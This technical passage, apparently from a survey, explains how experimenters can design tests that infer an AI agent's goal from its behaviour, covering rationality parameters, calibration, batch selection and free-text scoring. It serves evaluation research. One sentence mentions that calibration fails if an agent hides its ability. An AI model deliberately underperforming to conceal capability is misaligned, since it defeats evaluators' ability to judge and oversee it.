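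Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to move to a marked square on a grid it could see in full. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which covered five sizes and six wall densities. The share of moves that were optimal fell steadily as the grids grew and the walls became denser. The model had the same instructions throughout, so an observer who attributed poor performance to a lack of interest in the square would have concluded that the model was less interested in it on larger grids.

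A calibration test, in which all the listed goals call for the same behavior, can separate inability from indifference. Its result shows only how well the agent can carry out that behavior. Here, the experimenter could use a level in which both the coin and the right-hand end lie beyond a ledge as high as the first. Before any other test, this level provides no information about the goal. After one miss at the first ledge, it provides 0.087 nats about the goal on average, whereas trying the first ledge again provides only 0.002. If the test shows that the agent can jump, the earlier miss was strong evidence against the coin goal, whose probability drops to 0.10. If it shows that the agent can't jump, the miss was not evidence about the goal, and the probability returns to 0.5.

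A calibration test has to measure the same competence as the main test. In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments, a success rate from small grids would have overestimated the agent's success on large ones. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the target, caused no statistically significant change in performance, so these changes offer a way to match difficulty. Calibration also fails if the agent has a reason to hide its ability, because the rival goals then no longer predict the same behavior in the calibration test.

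Experimenters can apply what they learn about competence to later tests. For example, *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) infers what a simulated teammate can do and uses the estimate to plan the next task.

### Fixing, averaging or fitting the parameter

An experimenter who doesn't know $\beta$ can treat it in three ways. The simplest is to fix it at a best guess $\beta_0$ and score each test with the predictions $p(y \mid g, \beta_0, t)$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes fixing $\beta$ as standard practice when researchers infer a reward function from human feedback.

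The Bayesian treatment is to average over a prior for $\beta$,

$$p(y \mid g, t) = \sum_\beta P(\beta \mid g)\, p(y \mid g, \beta, t),$$

and to compute expected information gain (EIG) from the averaged predictions. If the agent has the same $\beta$ in every run, the experimenter must average the probability of the whole sequence of responses, not of each response separately.

The last option, as in KL-optimality, is to take one goal as true and let its rival use whatever value of $\beta$ fits best.

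The three treatments can rank tests differently when both goals favor the same action by different amounts. In a test of degree, a coin-seeker values reaching the exit 2 units more than avoiding it, while an agent heading for the right-hand end values reaching it 0.5 units more. In a test of direction, the coin-seeker values reaching the exit 0.5 units more than avoiding it, and its rival values avoiding it 0.5 units more than reaching it. The scores below are in nats. The last row assumes that the agent seeks the coin with $\beta = 1$.

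| Treatment of $\beta$ | Test of degree | Test of direction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.046 | 0.030 | Degree |
| Averaged over 0.2 and 5, equally likely | 0.004 | 0.105 | Direction |
| Best fit for the rival, from 0.2 to 5 | 0 | 0.044 | Direction |

The test of degree scores zero in the last row because a rival with $\beta = 4$ behaves exactly like a coin-seeker with $\beta = 1$ (4 × 0.5 = 1 × 2). In the test of direction, no positive $\beta$ can make the rival prefer the exit.

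Fixing $\beta$ can also lead to the wrong conclusion. If the agent seeks the coin with $\beta = 0.25$, it takes the exit in 62% of runs of the test of degree. An experimenter who assumes $\beta = 1$ expects the same rate from an agent heading for the right-hand end. After about 21 runs, that experimenter would typically be 99% sure of the wrong goal.

Averaging and best fit disagree when the prior on $\beta$ is narrow. If the experimenter puts 95% probability on $\beta = 1$ and 5% on $\beta = 4$, averaging picks the test of degree again (0.045 against 0.037). Best fit still gives that test zero, because it ignores how improbable $\beta = 4$ is. Averaging is therefore better when the experimenter has evidence about competence, such as calibration results. Best fit is safer when the prior on $\beta$ would be a guess, provided the experimenter can set a sensible range for $\beta$.

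### Information about the goal or about everything

An experimenter who averages over $\beta$ must still decide what counts as information. One option is to count only information about the goal. The other is to count information about the goal and $\beta$ jointly, which equals

$$I(g, \beta; y \mid t) = I(g; y \mid t) + \sum_g P(g)\, I(\beta; y \mid g, t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The first term is the information about the goal, and the second is the information about $\beta$ that the test would provide if the goal were known. *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds* (2021) likewise defines separate scores for learning which model is true and for learning a model's parameters.

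The choice matters in this example, where $\beta$ is 0.2 or 5 with equal probability. In one test, both goals favor the same option by 1 unit, and the agent picks that option with probability 0.55 if $\beta$ is 0.2 and 0.99 if it is 5. In the other test, the goals favor opposite options by 0.2 units, and the agent picks its preferred option with probability 0.51 if $\beta$ is 0.2 and 0.73 if it is 5.

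| Test | About the goal | About $\beta$, given the goal | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals agree, by 1 unit | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Goals disagree, by 0.2 units | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Joint scoring picks the test on which the goals agree, although it cannot reveal anything about the goal by itself.

Defenders of joint scoring can reply that learning $\beta$ first makes later tests more informative about the goal. An experimenter who knew $\beta$ would gain an average of 0.056 nats about the goal from the second test, nearly twice the 0.029 available without that knowledge. But one calibration run with the first test does not achieve that gain. Running the first test and then the second provides 0.036 nats about the goal, while running the second test twice provides 0.054, partly because those runs also reveal something about $\beta$.

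The reply is right in other cases. Suppose the agent has learned exactly one of four skills: jumping, climbing, swimming or pushing blocks. The experimenter has four coin levels, each with a coin that can be reached only by using a different one of these skills. In the level that matches its skill, the agent collects the coin with probability 0.9 if it seeks coins and 0.1 if it doesn't. There is also a calibration level with four routes to its only exit, one for each skill, so the agent's route reveals its skill. Running the calibration level and then the matching coin level provides 0.368 nats of information about the goal, while the best two-run plan that starts with a coin level provides only 0.137. An experimenter who looks one run ahead and counts only information about the goal would start with a coin level, because the calibration level alone provides no such information. Joint scoring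 would correctly start with the calibration level.

The two examples differ in whether the calibration result changes what the experimenter does next. A fixed set of tests gives the same information in any order, so calibrating first helps only if the result affects which tests to run later or whether to stop. Scoring whole plans by how much they reveal about the goal is the most reliable approach, but it takes more computation.

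Calibration sometimes requires no new tests. In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same moves, so records of the trained agent in those levels already show how reliably it makes them. These records are a good guide to its competence in new levels of similar difficulty.

### Borth's total entropy

Joint scoring dates from 1975, when Borth proposed a "total entropy" criterion for learning both which model is true and what its parameters are. Friston and colleagues use a similar criterion that sums separate terms for information about models, parameters and hidden states. *Developments of the total entropy utility function* (McGree, 2017) shows how to estimate Borth's criterion efficiently for discrete data, such as an agent's choices.

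Moffat, Hainy and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments*, tested the total entropy criterion in ecology. An experimenter gives a predator between 1 and 300 prey and counts how many it eats in 24 hours. Four models predict how the count depends on the number of prey, and each has two or three unknown parameters. The researchers simulated runs of 25 observations, with ten parameter settings for each model and 30 repetitions of each setting. When they chose each experiment by total entropy, using the results so far, they estimated the parameters more precisely and identified the true model better than with a plan fixed in advance. This comparison doesn't show that total entropy identifies the model faster than a criterion aimed only at the model.

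*Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2023) examines what happens when the prior on the parameters is wrong. It compares two models of how memory fades, a power law and an exponential curve. In 800 simulated experiments, the parameters came from a different distribution than the experimenter assumed. The results at first favored the wrong model, and choosing each test for the information it was expected to give about the model made this worse than following a fixed schedule. The adaptive method kept choosing tests on which the models' predictions seemed to differ because the assumed parameter values were wrong.

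Sloman and colleagues had hoped that total entropy would help by leading the experimenter to learn the parameters too. It seemed to help with one of the two wrong priors and hurt with the other. They describe a more demanding remedy from a study of how people choose between earlier and later rewards, which used three quarters of its trials to learn the parameters before comparing models. They also advise simulating the experiment with parameters drawn from several distributions, to check whether it still finds the true model. For an AI agent, this means simulating each goal with values of $\beta$ that are unlikely under the prior.

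They also suggest adding the entropy of the predicted response to the score, to encourage exploration. That would be risky with a stochastic agent, because it could favor a worthless test over a useful one. Among the four tests of the coin and the right-hand end, test 1 is worthless but would score 0.693, while test 3 would score only 0.525.

### Misjudged rationality in reward inference

Researchers first met this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann recount the history in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The earliest methods looked for rewards that made the observed behavior better than the alternatives. From 2008, most researchers assumed Boltzmann-type noise instead, which described human behavior better on several data sets. In 2015, Evans and co-workers showed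 that this assumption fails when people make systematic mistakes, such as planning only a short way ahead, because someone who repeats a mistake then seems to want the result. Evans and co-workers inferred the bias and the preferences together.

Overestimating $\beta$ can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose two goals favor opposite options by 1 unit. If the experimenter assumes $\beta = 5$, a single choice shifts the odds by 148 to 1. But if the true value is 0.2, the agent picks the option its goal disfavors 45% of the time, so the experimenter is often almost certain of the wrong goal. Here the opposite mistake only wastes time, because an experimenter who assumes 0.2 when the true value is 5 needs about 25 runs to reach the confidence that one run would justify. In the test of degree, however, underestimating $\beta$ also misleads the experimenter, because it makes a very reliable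 agent heading for the right-hand end look like a less reliable coin-seeker.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The method first cycles through all available environments, because its measure of information depends on the unknown reward and is unreliable until there is a rough estimate of that reward. It then picks the environment with the most information left to gain. In simulations, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. The main guarantees assume that $\beta$ is known. If the assumed value is wrong, they hold with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behavior under the assumed model.

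A single $\beta$ may also be too simple. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying it between comparisons, so that judgments likely to reflect a bias count for less. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own rationality value, because a person demonstrating the task may attend to some features and neglect others. When the robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on a neglected feature, the method raises the value for that feature and lowers the rest. An experimenter testing an AI agent could similarly allow for the possibility that it is careful about walls but careless about coins.

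Another approach drops the Boltzmann formula and learns from examples how agents with each goal behave. *GRAIL* (2026) trains one policy per goal on imperfect demonstrations, then picks the policy that best matches a new agent's path. With six candidate goals and only 10% of the path visible, its three versions identified the goal 42% to 47% of the time, compared with 31% for an earlier method, GRAQL, and 17% for guessing. The results varied widely between trials, so the advantage is uncertain. The method also needs demonstrations from agents whose goals are known and who make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent under test.

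### What behavior alone cannot settle

No amount of testing can fully separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and the planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy. They prove that every reward function fits every policy if one can choose the planner freely. For example, a planner that outputs the observed behavior regardless of the reward is compatible with any goal. The pair $(-p, -R)$, an agent that wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible, also behaves exactly like $(p, R)$.

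Here, the competing explanations can agree in every environment. If the agent acts optimally, well-chosen environments can remove the experimental unidentifiability that Amin and Singh described, but they can't remove this kind. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit, and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Someone who acts on an inferred reward therefore can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions that behavior alone can't supply.

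A finite list of goals with a stated range of competence is an assumption of this kind. In the Boltzmann formula, reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the values leaves every probability unchanged, so a coin-seeker with $\beta = 2$ behaves exactly like a coin-avoider with $\beta = -2$. No test can distinguish the two, but requiring $\beta$ to be positive excludes the coin-avoider. The experimenter may have good reason for this requirement, such as knowing that training rewarded the agent for collecting coins, but the posterior on the goals still depends on the requirement. If two combinations of goal and competence predict the same behavior in every available test, the tests leave their prior odds unchanged.

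The ambiguity also arises in less contrived cases. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in some grids where no door needed opening. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. It may have valued keys, or its planning may have drifted toward conspicuous objects. An experimenter can test these explanations once they are specific. If the model is drawn to conspicuous objects in general, it should also drift toward ones that are not keys. But if the supposed planning error affects only keys, and always by as much as valuing keys would, no behavioral test can distinguish the two explanations.

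## Choosing several tests: redundancy and tests that work only together

An experimenter who runs tests in parallel has to choose the whole batch before seeing any result. Scoring each test separately can mislead the experimenter, because high-scoring tests may all supply the same information, while tests that score zero on their own may settle the question when combined.

### Why the best single tests can make a poor batch

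In the three-goal example, tests P and R have the same expected information gain (EIG), 0.332 nats, and each separates the pair of goals that the other misses. Suppose the experimenter also has four levels that differ from P only in their scenery. All six tests tie, so a rule that selects the five highest-scoring tests may select P and its four copies and leave out R. If R scored slightly lower, the rule would always leave it out.

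| Batch | Sum of separate scores | Information from the whole batch | Chance of naming the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.332 | 0.332 | 40% |
| P and one copy | 0.664 | 0.470 | 40% |
| P and four copies | 1.66 | 0.608 | 34% |
| P and R | 0.664 | 0.614 | 16% |

P and R together provide more information than P and its four copies. The separate scores of those five tests add up to 1.66 nats, which is more than the 1.10 nats of uncertainty among the three goals. But no number of P trials can provide more than 0.637 nats, because the right-hand end and the wall predict the same behavior in all of them.

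Choosing the batch in advance also lowers the expected information. If the experimenter could see the result of P before choosing the other test, the expected total would be 0.650 nats instead of 0.614.

### Joint information and the greedy algorithm

The remedy is to score the batch as if it were a single test whose response is the full list of results. For a batch $B$ of tests $t_1, \dots, t_b$, the averaged prediction is

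$$m(y_1,\dots,y_b \mid B) = \sum_g P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{b} p(y_i \mid g, t_i),$$

and the joint information is

$$F(B) = H\big(m(\cdot \mid B)\big) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_g P(g)\,H\big(p(\cdot \mid g,t_i)\big).$$

The subtracted term is the policy randomness, which adds up across tests because the runs are independent once the goal is fixed. The first term grows more slowly when the results overlap, since the experimenter can partly predict one result from another.

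It follows that a test adds less to a larger batch. If batch $A$ is part of batch $B$, then for any further test $t$

$$F(A\cup\{t\})-F(A)\;\ge\;F(B\cup\{t\})-F(B).$$

Mathematicians call this property submodularity, or diminishing returns. R provides 0.332 nats alone but adds only 0.282 to a batch that already contains P.

Finding the best batch usually means searching an enormous number of combinations. With 100 candidate tests there are about 17 trillion batches of ten. A greedy algorithm needs fewer than 1,000 scores:

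1. Start with an empty batch.
2. For each remaining test, calculate the joint information of the batch with that test added.
3. Add the test that gives the highest total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

If the algorithm starts with P, it chooses R next because R adds 0.282 nats, compared with 0.138 for a copy of P and 0.017 for Q.

George Nemhauser and co-workers proved in 1978 that this algorithm reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score for a batch of the same size, if the score is submodular and never falls as the batch grows. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal proved in *BatchBALD* (2019) that joint information is such a score if the results are independent given the quantity the experimenter wants to learn. This condition holds when the experimenter is choosing among fully specified goals and the runs are independent. It can fail when the agent's competence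 is unknown or when the experimenter merges several goals into one class. The guarantee also assumes accurate scores, and it compares the greedy batch with the best batch fixed in advance, not with the best plan that uses earlier results to choose later tests.

### BatchBALD and cheaper methods

BatchBALD applies the greedy algorithm to training neural networks. The learner requests labels for several images at once, and the unknown is the network's parameters rather than an agent's goal. Before 2019, researchers usually chose the images with the highest individual scores under BALD, the single-question version.

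Kirsch and colleagues showed the weakness of that practice on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They put three slightly noisy versions of every image in the training set and requested labels in batches of ten. Choosing the top ten by BALD did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD performed well despite the near-copies. On the original digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and BALD needed 250. On a harder set with 47 classes of letters and digits, BatchBALD beat random choice but BALD again did not.

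The joint score becomes harder to compute as the batch grows, because each added test multiplies the number of possible result lists. Kirsch and colleagues calculated it exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch, then estimated it from 10,000 samples. An experimenter with a short list of goals can easily calculate it exactly for a larger batch. Ten yes-or-no tests, for example, have only 1,024 possible result lists.

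For large batches, the method by Zhang and colleagues first draws candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to a power of their individual scores. Random drawing can still pick duplicates. For example, a draw of two from P, its four copies and R would miss R two thirds of the time. The method therefore groups the candidates by how much information they share and takes one from each group.

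*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to evaluating large AI models, choosing benchmark questions by how much each answer should reveal about a model's overall score. In its experiments, choosing questions in batches and planning several steps ahead both performed about as well as choosing one question at a time, probably partly because its statistical model treats scores as normally distributed. Under that assumption, for fixed settings, the information expected from a question does not depend on the answers so far, so there is little to gain from waiting for them.

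BayesAME groups questions on which earlier models had identical records. When many questions share a group, it chooses among them at random, because the new model may respond differently to questions that the grouping treats as equivalent. That possibility is also a reason to run several slightly different levels when testing for goals, even though the extra levels don't raise the joint score.

In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) argues for a different score when the aim is to predict a model's results on benchmarks it has not been run on. Entropy favors benchmarks that the selected ones predict poorly, and mutual information favors benchmarks that the others predict well. Neither directly rewards a benchmark for predicting the rest. Smola's "coverage" scores do, and they chose better subsets. An experimenter who wants to forecast an agent's behavior in many untested situations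 has a similar aim, but one who wants to know which goal on a list is right should still use joint information.

### When repeating a test is useful

Repeating a test can add information. After one run of test 2, there is a 30% chance of choosing the wrong goal, because an agent with either goal often takes the action that is less likely under that goal. More runs average out this randomness.

| Runs of test 2 | Total information (nats) | Added by the last run |
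|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.025 |

Ten runs provide about two thirds of the 0.693 nats needed to identify the goal with certainty. The gain per run falls, and switching to another test would not avoid this. After one run of test 2, a run of test 3 adds 0.073 nats, compared with 0.085 if it came first.

Repeating a test is redundant once the experimenter knows the response rate well enough and the remaining goals predict the same rate. After five runs of P, the experimenter nearly always knows whether the agent takes the exit 90% or 10% of the time. All further runs of P together can add at most 0.028 nats of information, while a single run of R would add about 0.25.

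These figures assume independent runs. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) distinguishes noise that changes between repetitions from persistent noise, which gives the same result every time. If the noise in test 2 were persistent, ten runs would provide 0.082 nats, the same as one. A language model set to always choose its most probable next word behaves much like this, so the experimenter would have to vary the prompt or sample the responses at random.

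### Tests that are worthless alone

Suppose an agent steers by a map and its goal is either the coin or the wall. The experimenter thinks the two goals are equally likely, and that the agent is equally likely to read the map correctly or mirror-reversed. In the first level, the map shows the coin on the left and the wall on the right. An agent that turns left could be a coin-seeker that reads the map correctly or a wall-seeker that reads it in reverse. In the second level, the map shows both on the left, so the turn reveals only how the agent reads the map. Neither level alone provides information about the goal, but the two together identify it.

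This breaks the rule of diminishing returns, because the second level adds nothing to an empty batch but 0.693 nats to a batch containing the first. The two results are not independent given the goal, since both depend on how the agent reads the map. If every goal on the list fixed all the response probabilities and the runs were independent, a test that was worthless alone would add nothing to any batch. Such tests can become decisive together only when something besides the listed goal links their results, such as an unknown skill, a merging of several goals, or an earlier action that changes what a later one reveals.

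*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows how inefficient it can be to always run the test with the highest immediate gain. Its counterexample resembles the map problem with many more goals. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely goals, each with a different ten-digit binary number. One test reveals whether the agent reads the map in reverse. Ten others each reveal one digit of the goal's number, but with 0 and 1 swapped if the agent reads the map in reverse. An experimenter who runs these 11 tests can identify the goal.

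Another 1,024 tests each check for one goal. Each provides only 0.008 nats of information, but the 11 useful tests provide none until the experimenter has run one of them. The greedy experimenter therefore checks the goals one by one, which takes about 512 tests on average. In general, if $n$ is the number of combinations of goal and map-reading (2,048 here), choosing tests greedily by information gain takes at least $n/(4\log_2 n)$ times as many tests as the best plan. Golovin and colleagues proved that choosing each test to reduce the chance of naming the wrong goal fails in the same way.

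Counting information about the map-reading as well would solve this problem, but that approach has its own counterexample. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely goals, one test for each, and the experimenter only needs to know whether one particular goal is the true one. One test is enough to find out. But all 1,000 tests provide the same amount of information about the exact goal, so with an unlucky order the experimenter could run about 500 of them.

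### Cutting the links between goals

Golovin and colleagues' solution, EC2 (equivalence class edge cutting), works on pairs of complete hypotheses. In the map problem, a complete hypothesis specifies both the goal and how the agent reads the map.

1. Link every two hypotheses that have different goals. Give each link a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
2. For each test, work out which links each possible result would cut. A result cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses.
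3. Run the test with the highest expected weight of newly cut links. If the tests have different costs, divide by the cost first.
4. Stop when no links remain, because all the surviving hypotheses then have the same goal.

The map problem has four hypotheses with probability 1/4 each, and four links with a total weight of 0.25. Either level rules out two hypotheses and cuts three of the links, so it scores 0.1875 even though alone it gives no information about the goal. The other level then cuts the last link. With 1,024 goals, EC2 needs only the 11 useful tests. It also solves the second counterexample, because it draws no links between goals that the experimenter doesn't need to distinguish.

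EC2 has a guarantee because its score does have diminishing returns, even when the experimenter reacts to each result. Its expected cost is at most

$$2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$$

times that of the best plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 2,048 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 16.

The guarantee assumes that each hypothesis determines the result of every test. Golovin and colleagues extend it to noisy tests by treating every possible pattern of results as a separate hypothesis. If the patterns cannot identify the goal with certainty, Golovin and colleagues group them by the decision each would lead to, so that EC2 reaches the same decision as running every test would. But for an agent that acts at random, the bound soon becomes useless. With two equally likely goals and ten different tests like test 2, the rarest pattern under either goal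 has a probability of about 3 in a million. The bound then allows 26 times as many tests as the best plan uses, when there are only ten tests to run.

Chen and colleagues found that pure noise can outscore an informative test if we take the shortcut of shrinking each link by the probabilities that its two hypotheses gave to the observed result, instead of cutting it. In their example, a fair coin flip scores 0.18 and a noiseless, informative test scores 0.112. The same happens with the four tests of the coin and the right-hand end, where the worthless test 1 scores 0.188 and test 3 scores 0.106.

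Their own method, ECED, divides each of those probabilities by the probability of the hypothesis's most likely response. It then subtracts a term so that a test scores zero when all hypotheses make identical predictions. Zhang and colleagues' formula lacks this term, so it gave a biased coin flip a positive score. ECED is guaranteed to use a near-optimal number of tests, but only when responses are yes-or-no and equally noisy under every hypothesis. Test 2 meets this condition, with 30% noise under both goals, but Test 3 doesn't, because a coin-seeker takes its less likely action 2% of the time and its rival does so 30% of the time.

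These methods are rarely necessary for fully specified goals. Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 proof that greedily maximizing information gain is near-optimal when test results are independent given the quantity of interest. EC2 and ECED are worth considering when the experimenter has merged goals or has to learn about the agent's abilities while testing.

### Looking several steps ahead

Within a single episode, an early action may matter only because of what it makes possible later. Murjani and Patel studied this by choosing whole sequences of actions to tell their rival models apart. In all four of their environments, every possible first action had an EIG of exactly zero.

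Murjani and Patel compared greedy design, which adds the best-looking action at each step, with an exhaustive search over sequences just long enough to separate the models. When several actions tie, the greedy rule takes the first on its list, so they ran it twice, the second time with the list reversed. The table shows the probability that the chosen sequence produces a result to which the two models assign different probabilities.

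| Environment | Greedy | Greedy, list reversed | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a cue to remember | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slot machines that swap payoffs after a win | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Slot machines with a secret sequence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maze that rotates | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Greedy design failed outright on the slot machines with a secret sequence. The experimenter has to play two different machines in the right order to unlock the payoff, and neither play alone reveals anything. In the rotating maze, whether greedy design succeeded depended only on the order of the list.

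Looking ahead solves the problem only if the plan is long enough. Murjani and Patel built corridors of different lengths in which the revealing action is available only in the last room. A search always found the right sequence when it looked as many steps ahead as there were rooms, and found nothing when it looked fewer steps ahead. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, looking eight steps ahead involves 65,536 histories. But their algorithm for comparing two models finds the required length quickly, so the experimenter knows in advance how large the search will be.

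In the four original environments, the designed tests produced no better data than random actions did. In three of them, the designed policy was itself an even random mix of the actions, and in the fourth the difference was smaller than the variation between repetitions. The separating sequences in all four were only two to four steps long, so random actions soon produced them. The corridors have longer sequences. The figures are average base-10 logarithms of the odds in favor of the true model, starting from even odds.

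| Rooms in corridor | Random, 5 runs | Designed, 5 runs | Random, 25 runs | Designed, 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 3.01 | 8.49 | 15.05 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.01 | 3.43 | 15.05 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 3.01 | 1.51 | 15.05 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 3.01 | 0.39 | 15.05 |

Five designed runs bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1, regardless of the corridor's length. With eight rooms, even 25 random runs typically leave them at about 2.5 to 1. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the 0.06 is an average over ten repetitions of five runs and corresponds to roughly one successful run in 50. Random actions are also a weak baseline. Murjani and Patel describe a standard heuristic that replays a known route to a chosen state and then acts at random. With eight rooms, the designed test was about 8 times as likely as this heuristic to produce a separating result, compared with 256 times as likely as random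 actions.

When the tests are separate levels rather than steps in one episode, an experimenter can look ahead modestly by scoring them in pairs. A hundred tests make 5,050 pairs, including those that use the same test twice, and scoring them all would reveal the two map levels. There are 171,700 groups of three, again counting repeats, which is still manageable for a short list of goals. An experimenter who finds that every test scores close to zero on its own should try scoring them in groups before concluding that they are useless.

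Another approach is to do the lookahead during training. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play Twenty Questions with a reward for information about the hidden answer. The reward for a question can include the information gained from the next few questions, with later gains counting for less. They report that this can improve information gathering when a good first question reveals little by itself. The trained model then chooses its questions without searching through possible continuations each time.

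## Scoring tests when the agent answers in free text

All the criteria so far require the probability of each response under each goal. These probabilities are easy to write down when the agent either takes an exit or doesn't, but much harder when the agent is a language model that answers in sentences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token answers, too many to list. Many answers also mean the same thing, such as "I'd get the coin first" and "Coin, then exit". And a goal stated in words, such as "the agent wants the coin", doesn't determine the probability of either answer.

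An experimenter can sort the answers into a few categories, use a language model to imitate an agent with each goal, train a classifier to recognize the goals, or compare the answers by meaning.

### Sorting answers into categories

Suppose the agent describes its next move in words, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether the description amounts to taking the marked exit. This sorts the answers into two categories, so the earlier formulas apply. The experimenter still needs the probability of each category under each goal, which can come from a Boltzmann policy or from sorting simulated answers.

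Sorting the agent's answers into categories can't add information about its goal, because the judge's verdict depends on the goal only through the text. Sorting discards any reasons the agent gave, and the judge's mistakes lose more information. The table shows the expected information gain (EIG), in nats, when the judge picks the wrong category at random.

| Test | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
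|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

Judging errors most affect tests that rely on a rare answer, because false reports of that answer soon outnumber true ones. These scores assume that the experimenter knows the error rate and has built it into the predictions. An experimenter who ignores a 10% error rate will treat a reported exit in test 4 as favoring the right-hand end by 100,000 to 1, when the correct ratio is 1.8 to 1. Checking the judge against careful human labels helps, but 10 mistakes in 100 answers are compatible with a true error rate from about 5% to 18%. The judge may also make different mistakes for different goals, for example by classifying long answers as coin-seeking.

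*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) avoids the judge by asking only multiple-choice questions. This works if the options cover the possible answers without overlapping. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model write the options. Compared with yes-or-no questions, this raised the success rate in the game 20 Questions from 82.9% to 89.2%, but lowered it in a murder mystery from 46% to 38%, apparently because the model wrote overlapping options.

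### Imitating each goal

A language model assigns a probability to every next token, so a model that imitates an agent with goal $g$ assigns a probability to a whole answer:

$$p(y \mid g,t)=\prod_k q_g(y_k \mid t, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

The experimenter can build one imitation per goal, either by prompting a model to act as if it had that goal or by fine-tuning a copy of the model on contrasting examples. The sampling method for long action sequences then estimates EIG from simulated answers. For each answer, the experimenter computes the probability under every imitation. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the prior, is $m(y \mid t)$.

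Having many wordings for one meaning is harmless in principle. If the choice of wording doesn't depend on the goal, it multiplies $p$ and $m$ by the same factor, which cancels out.

With ten goals, the experimenter must score each answer ten times, once under each goal, using a model whose token probabilities are available. Arnould and colleagues report that many current models don't provide these probabilities or put nearly all the probability on one token. They therefore ask a model to write its probabilities as numbers instead. They then soften the numbers so that a hypothesis that gave the observed answer zero probability keeps 30% of its weight relative to one that predicted it with certainty.

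The imitations are usually the largest source of error. A model told to want coins may write that it loves coins, while an agent that acquired the goal in training may never mention it, which makes the test's score too high. The score can also be too low if the imitations don't reproduce a subtle difference that real agents would show.

### The bias of nested Monte Carlo

With one fixed imitation per goal, $m$ is a short sum that the experimenter can compute exactly. But there are many ways to imitate a coin-seeker, with different prompts, personalities and levels of skill. If every combination counts as a hypothesis, the experimenter can only sample some of them. The usual nested Monte Carlo estimate simulates $N$ answers and, for each, averages the probabilities under $M$ freshly sampled hypotheses to approximate $m$:

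$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big[\log p(y_n \mid h_{n,0},t)-\log\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M p(y_n \mid h_{n,j},t)\Big].$$

Here $h_{n,0}$ is the hypothesis that produced answer $y_n$. The inner average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. The estimate subtracts this logarithm, so it tends to overstate how informative a test is. For example, suppose the experimenter estimates $m$ for test 2 by sampling from the two goals instead of summing over them. The expected score is then 0.169 nats with $M=1$, 0.126 with $M=2$ and 0.090 with $M=10$, while the true value is 0.082. With $M=1$ the expected score equals the Box–Hill score, so it also favors test 4.

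Simulating more answers doesn't remove this bias. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that the estimate converges to a wrong value if $N$ grows while $M$ stays fixed. In the long run, error falls fastest when $M$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$, but even then, cutting the typical error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

Sorting the answers into categories also helps here, because the experimenter can sample hypotheses once and average their probabilities for each category instead of drawing a new set for every answer. Cutting the error tenfold then takes only about 100 times as much computation. The estimate is still biased downward, because the average prediction of a few hypotheses tends to be less spread out than the average prediction of all of them.

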